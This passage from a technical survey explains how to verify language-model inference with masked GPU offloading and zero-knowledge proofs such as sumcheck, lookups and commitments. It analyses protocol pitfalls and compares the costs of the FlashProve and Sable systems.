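| Untrusted GPUs | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 645 to 1,010 | 211 to 261 |
| Tokens generated per second | 18.4 to 21.6 | about 1.8 |
| Trusted GPU's time per generated token | 19 to 27 ms | about 43 ms |
| Verifies results | yes | no |
| Hides weights from the untrusted GPUs | no | yes |

Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, mainly because its untrusted GPUs took 22 milliseconds per token and MOSAIC's took 479. But MOSAIC's times include making its masks, while Maverick's leave out the time it spent preparing masks in advance. A service that is busy all day would have to make masks while answering requests, so Maverick's advantage would be smaller there.

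Maverick can also hide weights that belong to the client. The client adds a secret pseudorandom matrix to the weights before uploading them. It has to do the preparation itself because nobody else may know that matrix. Merbaum and colleagues describe this extension but did not test it on a language model.

### Noise in floating point

Exact masks require converting values to whole numbers in a finite field. *SpliTEE* avoids this conversion by adding random noise to the floating-point values and removing its effect inside the enclave. It sets the amount of noise using differential privacy, which limits how much any one message can reveal about which input produced it. For any two inputs, the probabilities that they produce a given message differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means better privacy but more noise.

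Rounding limits how much noise the enclave can add. In 32-bit floating point, representable numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. If the enclave adds 1,000,000 to 0.1, the sum rounds to 1,000,000.125, and subtracting the noise gives 0.125. The designer therefore has to choose an ε that gives enough privacy without noticeably changing the model's answers.

*SpliTEE* tested two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The split system was nearly twice as fast as running everything in an Intel TDX virtual machine and at most 43% faster than a version of Slalom adapted to language models. With the noise, the prompt-reconstruction attack recovered no more than an unrelated prompt would have revealed. A better attack might recover more, whereas no attack can extract information about inputs hidden by a fresh, uniformly random mask.

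*SpliTEE* also assumes an honest-but-curious GPU, on the grounds that service providers care about their reputation. Adding a check would be harder than with field masks because it would have to allow for rounding errors.

### What a host learns from rejections

A host that returns a wrong result can also learn from whether the client accepts it. Suppose the client reuses a secret check vector s, and the host adds an error e to a correct result. The client accepts exactly when s·e = 0, so a host that can see the client's decision can use e to test a guess about s.

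In the example with s = (37, 58), the host could try adding the errors (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on, one at a time. The client rejects the first 22 but accepts the 23rd, (1, 22), because 37 + 22 × 58 = 1,313, which is 13 × 101. The host can then add any multiple of (1, 22) without being caught, as long as the client keeps s.

For any nonzero error e, exactly one in p of the possible vectors s satisfies s·e = 0. Each rejection rules out at most a fraction 1/p of the vectors, so after t rejections the next attempt passes with probability at most 1/(p − t). The soundness error therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of attempts, as in the earlier bound for reused secrets.

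An exact check does not leak the prompt in this way, because the hidden input cancels out of the comparison and acceptance depends only on s and e. A check with a tolerance may leak it, because whether an error passes could depend on the rounding of the hidden values. Even with an exact check, the client should verify a result before using it, so that its reaction to the final answer does not reveal how an error affected the hidden values.

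A designer can limit what the host learns in three ways.

- **Stop at the first rejection.** The host then gets only one wrong attempt per secret. If the client retries the request, it should use new masks as well, since an altered result may have changed the later hidden states.
- **Replace the secrets.** What the host learned about the old vector is then useless. A client can also do this after every request, in case it reveals a rejection without meaning to.
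- **Hide the outcome.** After a failed check, a client that masks its inputs can keep sending random vectors until the answer would normally have ended. The host cannot distinguish these from masked hidden states. If the client verifies everything at the end, the host can learn at most one accept-or-reject outcome per answer.

Hiding the outcome is the least reliable of these measures because a complaint, an immediate retry or a change of provider can reveal that a check failed. Even a client that tries to hide the outcome should therefore stop and replace its secrets after a rejection.

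## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

All the checks of a matrix product described so far need the weights or numbers computed from them, and the client of a closed model has neither. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider (the prover) does the computation that depends on the weights and sends evidence that the client (the verifier) can check without seeing the weights.

### The statement to prove

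The server must prove that the committed weights produce the given output from the given prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists model swapping and altered answers among the problems such a proof would expose.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, defines the claim exactly. The statement consists of the weight commitment, the prompt, the generated tokens, a decoding policy and a random number from the client. The policy sets the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. The client's number goes into the seed for random sampling, so the provider does not control the seed. The statement is true if a fixed integer version of the model, using the committed weights, generates exactly these tokens.

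Anything the statement leaves out remains unproved. Sable's statement includes a stopping rule, because without one a provider could cut a correct answer short and the proof would still pass. Solberg notes that Anthropic's FlashProve accepts a shortened reply and, by default, checks only one token. A system prompt that the provider secretly adds also changes the statement, so Sable's client must receive the full token sequence. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead has the provider commit to its hidden prompts along with the weights.

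A proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack*, the proof does not show that the committed model requires as much computation as its advertised size suggests.

Once the answer exists, a single pass over the prompt and answer together gives the model's next token at every position, as in prefill. The proof covers this pass, so the prover does not have to prove each decoding step separately.

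### Committing to the weights and fixing the arithmetic

Before serving any requests, the provider publishes its commitment to the weights, commonly the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the provider hashes each block of data, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any weight changes the root unless the provider can find two inputs with the same hash. To reveal one block, the provider sends it with the few hashes that connect it to the root.

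The commitment must be binding, so the provider cannot change the weights later. For closed weights it must also be hiding, so nobody can learn about the weights from it. A plain hash is binding but may not hide enough. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, explains that a row of low-precision weights has a small range of values, so an auditor who suspects a particular row could confirm the guess by computing its commitment. Mixing a secret random number into the commitment prevents this.

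The provider also has to express the model in field arithmetic. In Sable, hidden states are 24-bit integers, weights are 8-bit integers, and every scaling factor is a power of two. The field's prime is p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion. Solberg fixes every rounding rule, table and tie-break, so the model has exactly one correct output for each input and seed.

The provider has to serve this integer version. Song objects that production services run in floating point, and that an honest provider cannot prove an answer that differs from the integer model's. Song instead proposes checking a sample of the real floating-point steps against error bounds.

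### Reducing a matrix product to one random point

The main mathematical tool is the multilinear extension, a polynomial that agrees with a table of numbers wherever its variables are 0 or 1. For a 2 × 2 matrix C, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, it is

C(r₁, r₂) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)C₀₀ + (1 − r₁)r₂C₀₁ + r₁(1 − r₂)C₁₀ + r₁r₂C₁₁.

Setting r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, for example, gives the entry C₁₀. Other field elements give a weighted sum of all four entries. For a larger table, the position of each entry is a binary number b with one variable per bit, and the extension is

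V(r) = Σ_b eq(r, b)V(b), where eq(r, b) = Π_j [r_j b_j + (1 − r_j)(1 − b_j)].

If the matrix dimensions are not powers of two, the prover can pad the matrices with zeros until they are. The extension is called multilinear because no variable in it is squared.

If C = AB, then for any r₁ and r₂

C(r₁, r₂) = Σ_k A(r₁, k)B(k, r₂),

where k runs over the columns of A. For larger matrices, r₁ and r₂ are lists of numbers, one for each bit of the row and column positions. The verifier picks them at random. If the claimed C is wrong, its extension still equals the correct value at the random point with probability at most m/p, where m is the total number of bits in r₁ and r₂.

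The verifier cannot compute the sum without the weights, so it uses sumcheck, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. Suppose k has n bits.

1. The prover replaces the first bit of k with a variable t, adds up the terms for all values of the other bits, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁(t). It is quadratic, so three numbers describe it.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed sum. It draws a random number t₁, and the new claim is that the remaining sum equals g₁(t₁).
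3. They repeat this for each of the other bits, which halves the number of terms each time.
4. After n rounds, the claim is that A(r₁, t)B(t, r₂) equals a known number, where t = (t₁, …, tₙ). The prover supplies the two values, and the verifier multiplies them and compares.

The verifier still has to confirm the two values. A later step does this by opening the commitments.

Take the matrices from the Freivalds example, A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], with C = [19 22; 43 50], and work modulo 101. The verifier draws r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 5. The formula gives

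C(3, 5) = 8 × 19 − 10 × 22 − 12 × 43 + 15 × 50 = 166 ≡ 65.

The same kind of weighting gives A(3, 0) = −2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 7 and A(3, 1) = −2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 8. It also gives B(0, 5) = 10 and B(1, 5) = 12. The sum over k is 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166, as expected.

Here k has only one bit, so there is one round. Replacing k with t gives A(3, t) = 7 + t and B(t, 5) = 10 + 2t, and the prover sends

g(t) = (7 + t)(10 + 2t) = 70 + 24t + 2t².

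The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 ≡ 65, then draws t = 4 and calculates g(4) = 198 ≡ 97. The prover supplies A(3, 4) = 11 and B(4, 5) = 18, whose product is also 198.

Now suppose the prover claims that the bottom-right entry of C is 51. The claimed C(3, 5) becomes 80, and the true g no longer passes the first test. The prover can instead send, for example, 70 + 39t + 2t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 80 modulo 101. But at t = 4 this polynomial gives 56, while the committed matrices still give 97, so the verifier rejects the proof. This false polynomial would pass only if the verifier drew t = 0.

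Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, so each round adds at most 2/p to the soundness error. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and 1,024 tokens, the random point has 13 + 10 = 23 coordinates, which add at most 23/p, and the 13 rounds of sumcheck add at most 26/p. The total is at most 49/p, or about 1 in 43 million for Sable's prime. That is too high, so Solberg draws these random numbers from a larger field in which each element consists of four ordinary ones, much as a complex number consists of two real ones. This field has about 2¹²⁴ elements, which reduces the error to about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

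### How sumcheck resembles Freivalds' check

In the example, the row weights are u = (−2, 3) and the column weights are v = (−4, 5). The value C(3, 5) is uᵀCv, and the protocol tests whether it equals uᵀABv. Freivalds' check combines the columns of the result with a random vector, and the prepared check for single tokens combines the rows. Sumcheck starts from a combination of both rows and columns. All three methods work because a random combination rarely cancels a nonzero error.

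Freivalds' vector has an independent random entry for every column, which gives a soundness error of 1/p. The multilinear extension instead calculates all its weights from a few random numbers, 23 in the larger example, so the error is several times as large. In return, the verifier doesn't have to multiply by the weight matrix. It needs only one value of the matrix's extension, which the prover can reveal through the commitment.

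The prover saves work too. In the larger example, it combines the rows of the weight matrix once and the columns of the token matrix once, which takes about 76 million multiplications instead of the 68.7 billion in the original product. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that a specialised prover for matrix products can run a fraction of a percent slower than the multiplication itself. Nearly all the work in Sable's prover goes into commitments, lookups and other constraints (equations that the intermediate values must satisfy).

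### Softmax, activation and rounding

Sumcheck works on sums of products, so it cannot directly handle exponentials or rounding. SafetyNets (Ghodsi and colleagues, 2017) avoided the problem by using networks whose activation function squares its input. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) adapted sumcheck to the convolutions in image networks. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) combined sumcheck with lookup tables to handle language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

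In a lookup, the prover supplies the result of a non-linear step and shows that the input and result form a row of a public table. Sable's main table has 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million, which cover exponentials, activation values, reciprocals and ranges of integers. For example, the prover shows that a number lies between 0 and 15 by looking it up in the list of those 16 numbers.

A range lookup is enough to check rounding. To show that 43/16 rounds to 3, the prover shows that 43 + 8 − 16 × 3 = 3 lies between 0 and 15, where 8 is half of 16. A claimed result of 4 would give −13, which is 88 modulo 101 and outside the range. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) uses the same idea for division and square roots. The prover computes the answer in the ordinary way and supplies it as "advice", which a single range check confirms. Earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of relations for such operations.

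For softmax, Sable subtracts each attention score from the largest score in its row before looking up the exponential in a table. The table has no entries for negative inputs, so the proof fails if any score exceeds the claimed maximum. Another lookup shows that this maximum is one of the scores in the row. The prover then looks up a reciprocal to divide by the sum of the exponentials.

An argument called LogUp checks many lookups together. If the prover looks up a₁, …, a_N, and m(v) counts how often it uses table entry v, then

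Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ_v m(v)/(Z − v).

Suppose the table contains the integers 0 to 3, and the prover looks up 2, 2 and 3. Both sides equal 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3). Looking up 5 would add 1/(Z − 5) to the left side, and no choice of counts on the right could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z. If table rows have several entries, it first uses random coefficients to combine each row into one number, such as input + β × output.

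### Passing claims from the output back to the prompt

The proof starts from the answer, which the verifier already has. The prover uses range lookups to show that no other token's score exceeds the chosen token's. This leaves a claim about the value of the score matrix's extension at a random point.

Sumcheck turns that claim into one about the final weight matrix and one about the hidden states that entered it. The verifier checks the claim about the weights later, when the prover opens the commitment. The hidden states are the output of the previous layer, so the process continues backward through the model until the remaining claim is about the initial token vectors. The verifier knows the tokens, so it can reduce this to a claim about the committed table of vectors.

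A hidden state is often an input to more than one step, such as a matrix product and the addition after it. The prover then has claims about that hidden state at different random points, and another sumcheck combines these claims into one.

This argument works backward from the output, whereas the enclave's chain of checked products worked forward, with a correct input and a valid check guaranteeing a correct output. Except with small probability, a false claim about the output leads to a false claim about committed data.

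The prover must commit to the intermediate values before it learns the random numbers used to test them. Sable therefore goes through the model twice, first forward to compute and commit to these values, then backward for the sumchecks. The intermediate values for 16,384 tokens take up several terabytes, so the prover stores only the hidden states between layers and recomputes the rest. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also combines sumcheck with lookups, and proves complete replies from the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

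### Opening the commitments

At the end, the verifier has claims such as A(3, 4) = 11. Each value depends on every entry of the matrix, so the prover could not confirm it by revealing a few weights. The prover can instead calculate the value by repeatedly folding pairs of numbers into one.

The entries of A, in order, are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Folding with 4 turns the pair (1, 2) into −3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 5 and the pair (3, 4) into −3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 7. Folding (5, 7) with 3 then gives −2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 11, the claimed value.

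Sable's prover does this on an error-correcting encoding of the weights. It commits to each shorter list as it goes, and the verifier checks at random positions that each list follows from the one before. The code spreads errors out, so a false claim forces the prover to get many positions wrong. Sable checks 153 positions, and by Solberg's bound, a false claim passes with a probability of about 2⁻⁷³.

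### Replacing the verifier's random choices with a hash

In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to send random numbers throughout the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this exchange by computing each number from a hash of everything the prover has already sent, as in the hash-based version of Freivalds' check. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token sequence uses about half a million numbers computed this way.

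Sable must work in a fixed order. It first hashes the whole statement, including the model's constants, the prompt and the answer. It then adds the commitments to the intermediate values and the lookup counts, and only then draws the random numbers for testing the lookups.

A dishonest prover can again try many versions in private, so Sable requires the prover to solve a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ hashes before it learns which positions the verifier will check. With this work included, the chance of success is at most about 2⁻¹⁰³ per hash evaluation, so a prover that could evaluate 2⁶⁴ hashes would succeed with probability at most about 2⁻³⁹.

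### How a proof can accept a wrong result

The soundness of the proof depends on the random tests, the binding commitments and a set of constraints that only the correct computation can satisfy. A missing constraint can let a wrong answer pass even if the sumchecks and commitments work correctly.

A constraint is easiest to miss when values wrap round the modulus. In the rounding example, suppose the prover claims that 43/16 rounds to 22. The test value is 43 + 8 − 16 × 22 = −301, which is 2 modulo 101, so it lies between 0 and 15 and the false result passes. If the inputs never exceed 50, the correct result is at most 3, and a second lookup that limits the claimed result to between 0 and 3 rejects such false results.

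Small fields are fast, but the same problem can arise in them with realistic values. In Sable's normalisation step, the prover rescales a row's sum of squares by a power of two before looking up its inverse square root. For a sum of 130,050, multiplying by 2¹⁴ gives p + 32,767. In the field, this equals 32,767, which is within the table's range, so a cheating prover could use the wrong scale. Sable prevents this by limiting the input.

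Solberg found another gap when a random search during development produced wrapped values that passed a check on scaling. The finished system's tests include a forgery that changes every token generated by a small model. The verifier rejects this forgery, but would accept it if the numbers in one inequality were four times as large.

A missing constraint could also let the prover select a value that isn't one of the options. Suppose a proof uses the expression 10 + 4b to select either 10 or 14, where b should be 0 or 1. If nothing restricts b, the prover can set it to 5 and select 30. The constraint b(1 − b) = 0 prevents this.

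LogUp can fail when the number of lookups reaches the field's prime, p. Modulo 101, for example, looking up the invalid value 5 exactly 101 times adds 101/(Z − 5), which is zero, so the check misses the errors. A 16,384-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg divides the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts, so that no value can appear p times in a group.

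If the random numbers are derived badly, the prover can prove a false product. Suppose a designer calculates r₁ and r₂ from a hash of the prompt but leaves out the claimed matrix C. The prover then knows that the point will be (3, 5) before it chooses C. It can change the bottom row from (43, 50) to (48, 54), because the errors contribute −12 × 5 + 15 × 4 = 0 to C(3, 5). The claimed value is still 65, so an honest sumcheck for A and B still passes. Including C, or a commitment to it, in the hash prevents the attack.

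The verifier also needs the right public data, because a provider that supplies the lookup tables can choose ones that give whatever results it wants. Sable's verifier must therefore get a hash of the model's constants and tables from a trusted source, or compute the hash itself if the model is open. Sable's security proof also assumes that every weight is between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for open weights, but for closed weights the provider would have to prove it once per model, and Solberg has not implemented that proof.

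A correct mathematical proof of a protocol does not rule out bugs in the software that implements it. FlashProve's protocol has a computer-checked security proof, but its developers only tested the software. Tests should include false proofs as well as honest ones. Solberg corrupts the messages in a proof one at a time and confirms that the verifier rejects each corrupted proof.

### Correct, short and zero-knowledge proofs

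A proof of correctness makes it very unlikely that the verifier accepts a false statement. It may also be short, which means it is small and quick to check compared with the computation. If it is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, though people often use the term for any cryptographic proof of inference.

| System | Proves correctness | Size of proof or traffic | Zero knowledge |
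|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | yes | 106 to 477 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | yes | about 18.8 MB | yes |
| zkGPT | yes | 101 KB | yes |
| Interactive systems compared with zkGPT | yes | gigabytes | yes |

Plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge. In the 2 × 2 example, the verifier learns that A(3, 4) = 11. If it did not know A, this would give it the equation

6A₀₀ − 8A₀₁ − 9A₁₀ + 12A₁₁ ≡ 11 (mod 101).

Four independent equations of this kind would reveal the whole matrix.

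Sable also leaks weights when it opens the commitment. Its largest groups contain 2²³ weights, encoded as 2²⁴ numbers, and any half of those numbers are enough to calculate all the weights in the group. Each proof reveals 612 of the numbers at random positions. Allowing for repeats, someone who collects about 19,000 proofs can expect to have half of the numbers, and so can calculate the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for open-weight models. Sable's proofs also reveal information about the prompts, so a provider should not combine different clients' requests in one proof.

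To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover must hide both the opened data and the sumcheck messages. Solberg suggests adding random numbers to the encoded data and to the hashes in the Merkle tree, and masking the messages. Benno and colleagues use BlindFold, in which the prover sends hiding commitments to its sumcheck messages instead of the messages themselves. It must then show that the hidden numbers w would have passed the verifier's tests. To do this, it creates random numbers w′ that satisfy a relaxed form of the equations in those tests, receives a random r and works with the combination w + r·w′. The random numbers mask the real ones, and the verifier can still check the combined equations.

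Adding this protection may add little work for the prover. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports that VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to one family of proof systems with about 3% more prover work. However, a hiding commitment can sometimes support only a limited number of proofs. Solberg reports that FlashProve's commitment can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Song proposes a commitment without such a limit.

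A provider can also leak information by failing to produce a proof. An answer can lack a valid proof when the floating-point result differs from the integer model's, and whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model. Song shows that any failure rate above zero lets someone tell possible hidden values apart after enough queries. A closed service therefore needs a proof system that works for practically every honest answer. Song's target is at most one failure in about a million responses.

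## What zero-knowledge proofs cost on large models

The two leading proof systems for large models, FlashProve and Sable, usually need 40 to 95 times as much GPU time to prove an answer as a server needs to compute it, according to their developers' own measurements. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the model, the hardware, the number of tokens and the exact statement proved.

### Earlier systems

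In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of LLaMA-2-13B over 2,048 tokens on an Nvidia A100 GPU. According to Solberg, it spent another 986 seconds committing to the weights, which it has to do only once per model.

zkGPT followed in 2025 with a much smaller model. It proved GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. Its developers report 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. At that speed, 100 separate proofs for a 100-token answer would take about 36 minutes.

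DeepProve, a system from 2026, proves complete replies at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, so a 500-token reply from Gemma 3 takes nearly six minutes. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute and reduced the memory each machine needs. GPT-2 and Gemma 3 are far smaller than the models that companies sell access to.

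### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The developers used a 4-bit version of the weights published by a third party.

The prover needs just one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory because it works only with the parameters each token uses and loads the weights in layer-sized pieces (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The machine also needs about 290 gigabytes of system RAM to hold the weights.

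Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the speed for several batch sizes, where each request is a window of up to 1,024 tokens. A single request runs at 17.41 tokens per second, so its proof takes

1,024 / 17.41 ≈ 58.8 seconds.

A batch of 24 requests runs at 111.23 tokens per second and takes

24 × 1,024 / 111.23 ≈ 221 seconds.

This works out at 9.2 seconds of GPU time per request, 6.4 times less than a request takes on its own. The advertised speed of about 110 tokens per second is therefore consistent with 58.8 seconds for one proof. Part of the gain probably comes from loading each layer's weights once for all 24 requests. But a client in a full batch may wait almost four minutes for a proof instead of about one minute. Batches of 64 are only slightly faster, at 123.31 tokens per second, and are unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

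The speed is based on every token in the window, most of which may belong to the prompt. By default, each proof checks one output token, the highest-scoring token after the window. A batch of 24 proofs verifies 24 output tokens in 221 seconds. Verifying a 100-token answer this way would take 100 proofs and about 15 minutes of GPU time, even in full batches. Solberg notes that an optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than whether the token had the highest score. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which many services use to choose tokens.

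A proof is 18.78 megabytes, and the client downloads another 6.5 megabytes once per commitment. The client takes 21 seconds to verify a proof on one CPU thread and 17 seconds on 24, so more cores would not help much.

Committing to the weights takes the provider about 39 minutes. Each commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, which is about 16.5 million requests if every batch contains 24, but only 688,127 if the provider proves each request separately. One GPU running continuously with full batches would take almost five years to reach the limit. A service with 1,000 such GPUs would reach it in less than two days, so it would have to publish new commitments regularly.

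Pogorelec reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a widely used inference program, on eight H100s. At the heaviest load tested, the factor was about 94. Song says the comparison is with prefill, the processing of the prompt, which takes less GPU time per token than generating an answer. To prove everything it processes, a provider would need 72 to 94 proving GPUs for every GPU that handles prompts.

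FlashProve has a fast verifier written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. FlashProve's developers proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. An auditor can reasonably use the C++ verifier for routine work and re-check disputed or high-value answers with the Lean one.

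### Sable on a 32-billion-parameter model

Solberg tested Sable on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. The main test model was Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, which uses all of its 32.5 billion parameters for every token. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds. The sequence was a prompt of random tokens followed by a 16-token reply, and the proof covered the whole reply and the rule for stopping. A longer reply within the same total length would take about as long to prove, because the prover treats prompt and reply tokens almost alike. Random sampling did not noticeably change the time.

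Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together took 253 seconds, about a third less time per sequence than proving each alone. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, which has the same total number of tokens but four times as many attention scores, took 398 seconds. On this GPU, the prover ran out of memory with one sequence of 32,000 tokens and with eight sequences of 4,096.

Solberg's program for serving the integer model takes 1.86 seconds to process the prompt and generate the 16 tokens, so the proof takes 50 times as long. For the other two sizes, the factors are 45 and 41. SGLang, a common inference program, does the same work with an 8-bit floating-point version of the model in about 1.06 seconds, so the proof takes about 90 times as long as SGLang. If we count only SGLang's prefill, which takes 0.46 seconds, as in FlashProve's comparison, the factor is about 200.

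A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB (about 141 MB) and takes 1.1 seconds to download at one gigabit per second, or 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Verifying it takes 18.8 seconds on one CPU core. Compiled code runs for only 1.3 seconds of that time, and Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to take a few seconds. With the current software, a client on the faster connection could trust the answer about 112 seconds after the prover starts.

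Sable suits only open models, so a client with the same GPU could re-run the integer model in 1.86 seconds, a tenth of the time verification takes. The proof is useful to clients and auditors without such a GPU, who can check it at any later date.

A laptop owner could use Maverick instead. By the earlier estimate, Maverick's traffic for a 4,096-token prompt to Qwen3-32B would take about seven and a half minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Sable needs about 150 seconds for the same model and length, including the download and verification. Maverick is much faster for short prompts and long answers.

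Solberg plans to shorten the proof and add zero knowledge through recursion, in which a second proof shows that the verifier would accept the first. Solberg estimates that the first recursive layer would add about 10% to the computation needed for proving. So far, only the part that proves the verifier's hashing has been built. Running it for a 4,096-token proof would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time for the main proof. A version for closed models might therefore need little more computation.

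### The price of a 4,096-token request

Solberg uses a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the GPU. For Qwen2.5-32B, the proof then costs

92.5 / 3,600 × $2.50 ≈ $0.064,

or 6.4 cents. Computing the answer takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents, so the proof accounts for almost the entire price of the request. Per million tokens processed, the proof costs about $15.70 and the computation 32 cents.

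Proving four requests from the same client together reduces the cost to 4.4 cents per request. The proof for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. These prices hold only if the GPU is always busy. They exclude the one-time commitment, the roughly 24 minutes of compiling on each new machine, and the cost of storing and sending the proofs.

A service with a million such requests a day would need about 22 GPUs to compute the answers and 1,070 to prove them separately. The proofs would cost about $64,000 a day, which few providers would pay for ordinary chat. For the bank in the earlier example, 6.4 cents adds little to the cost of approving a large payment, but the wait of nearly two minutes before each payment may be a bigger problem.

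FlashProve cannot prove a 4,096-token request because its window is limited to 1,024 tokens. Splitting the request into four separate windows would not be equivalent, since attention connects every token to all the earlier ones. If an H100 also cost $2.50 an hour, a 1,024-token proof, which verifies one output token under the default policy, would cost 4.1 cents alone and 0.64 cents in a batch of 24.

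### What the integer model loses in accuracy

To use Sable, a provider has to serve an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, which raises the model's perplexity by 8.3%, from 5.151 to 5.580. Two common 8-bit versions raise perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. Maverick's conversion changes perplexity even less, because it uses integers only for matrix products.

The integer model's first choice of token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions in the test text. The effect on complete tasks is smaller. Solberg reports that the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88.6% to 88.0%. Such losses are probably acceptable for many uses, but a provider would have to test the integer model on its own tasks first.

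Storing the attention queries and keys as 8-bit integers causes much of the loss. Using 12 bits removed 37% of the difference in perplexity, while more precision in softmax or the activation function made almost no difference. But with 12-bit queries and keys, attention scores could reach about a billion, and Sable's table of exponentials has only 8.4 million entries. The prover would have to round every score before looking it up, which adds work for each pair of tokens.

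Some improvements add no overhead to the proof. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg chose how to divide the scaling between queries and keys for each group of attention heads separately. This removed 23% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit original in its first choice of token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Its developers ran no task benchmarks, so the effect on answers is unknown. These rates help explain why the optional check on a full reply has a looser criterion. If a provider served the 16-bit model and the differences were independent, a 100-token answer would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the integer model's choice at every token, even at the 6.8% rate. Agreement is usually higher on text the model wrote itself, but a strict check would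 still reject many long answers from honest providers.

Serving the integer model can also be slower. Sable's serving program takes 1.30 seconds to produce the first token after a 4,096-token prompt, almost three times SGLang's prefill time. Better software may narrow this gap.

### Why raw proving times mislead

Solberg compares systems by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. The result is in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

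| System and model | Hardware | Tokens processed | Output proved | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | one pass | 803 s | 30.2 | yes |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | not stated | one token | 21.8 s | unknown | yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 1,024 | one token | 58.8 s | 3.6 | yes |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | one token each | 221 to 226 s | 0.56 | yes |
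| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 16-token reply | 92.5 s | 0.69 | no |
| Sable, four sequences | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 16-token reply each | 253 s | 0.48 | no |
| Sable, long sequence | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 16-token reply | 398 s | 0.75 | no |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 16-token reply | 84.7 s | 6.27 | no |

**Mixture-of-experts models** can make a prover look faster or slower than it is. FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only 4% of its parameters for each token, so dividing the proving time by all 400 billion would make the time per parameter look 25 times lower than dividing by only the parameters used. Proving time also doesn't fall in proportion to the parameters used. Sable's proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes only 8% less time than its proof for Qwen2.5-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion parameters per token,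 about a tenth as many. Sable still has to prove the attention steps and handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights.

**The output proved** can differ even when token counts are similar. FlashProve's default proof confirms one new token, while Sable's confirms the whole reply. A client that needs a verified paragraph should check how long it takes to prove the whole paragraph, and whether the proof requires the exact tokens or accepts others with similar scores.

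Attention takes up a larger share of the proving work as the context grows. It adds little at 1,024 tokens but accounts for about half of Sable's proving work at 16,384. FlashProve's low work per token would probably rise with longer contexts, so its figures are a poor guide to the work needed to prove an answer about a long document.

**Hiding the weights** is essential for a closed model. The times for FlashProve and zkLLM include this protection, but Sable's do not. Adding it would increase Sable's proving time, so the table's comparison with FlashProve favors Sable.

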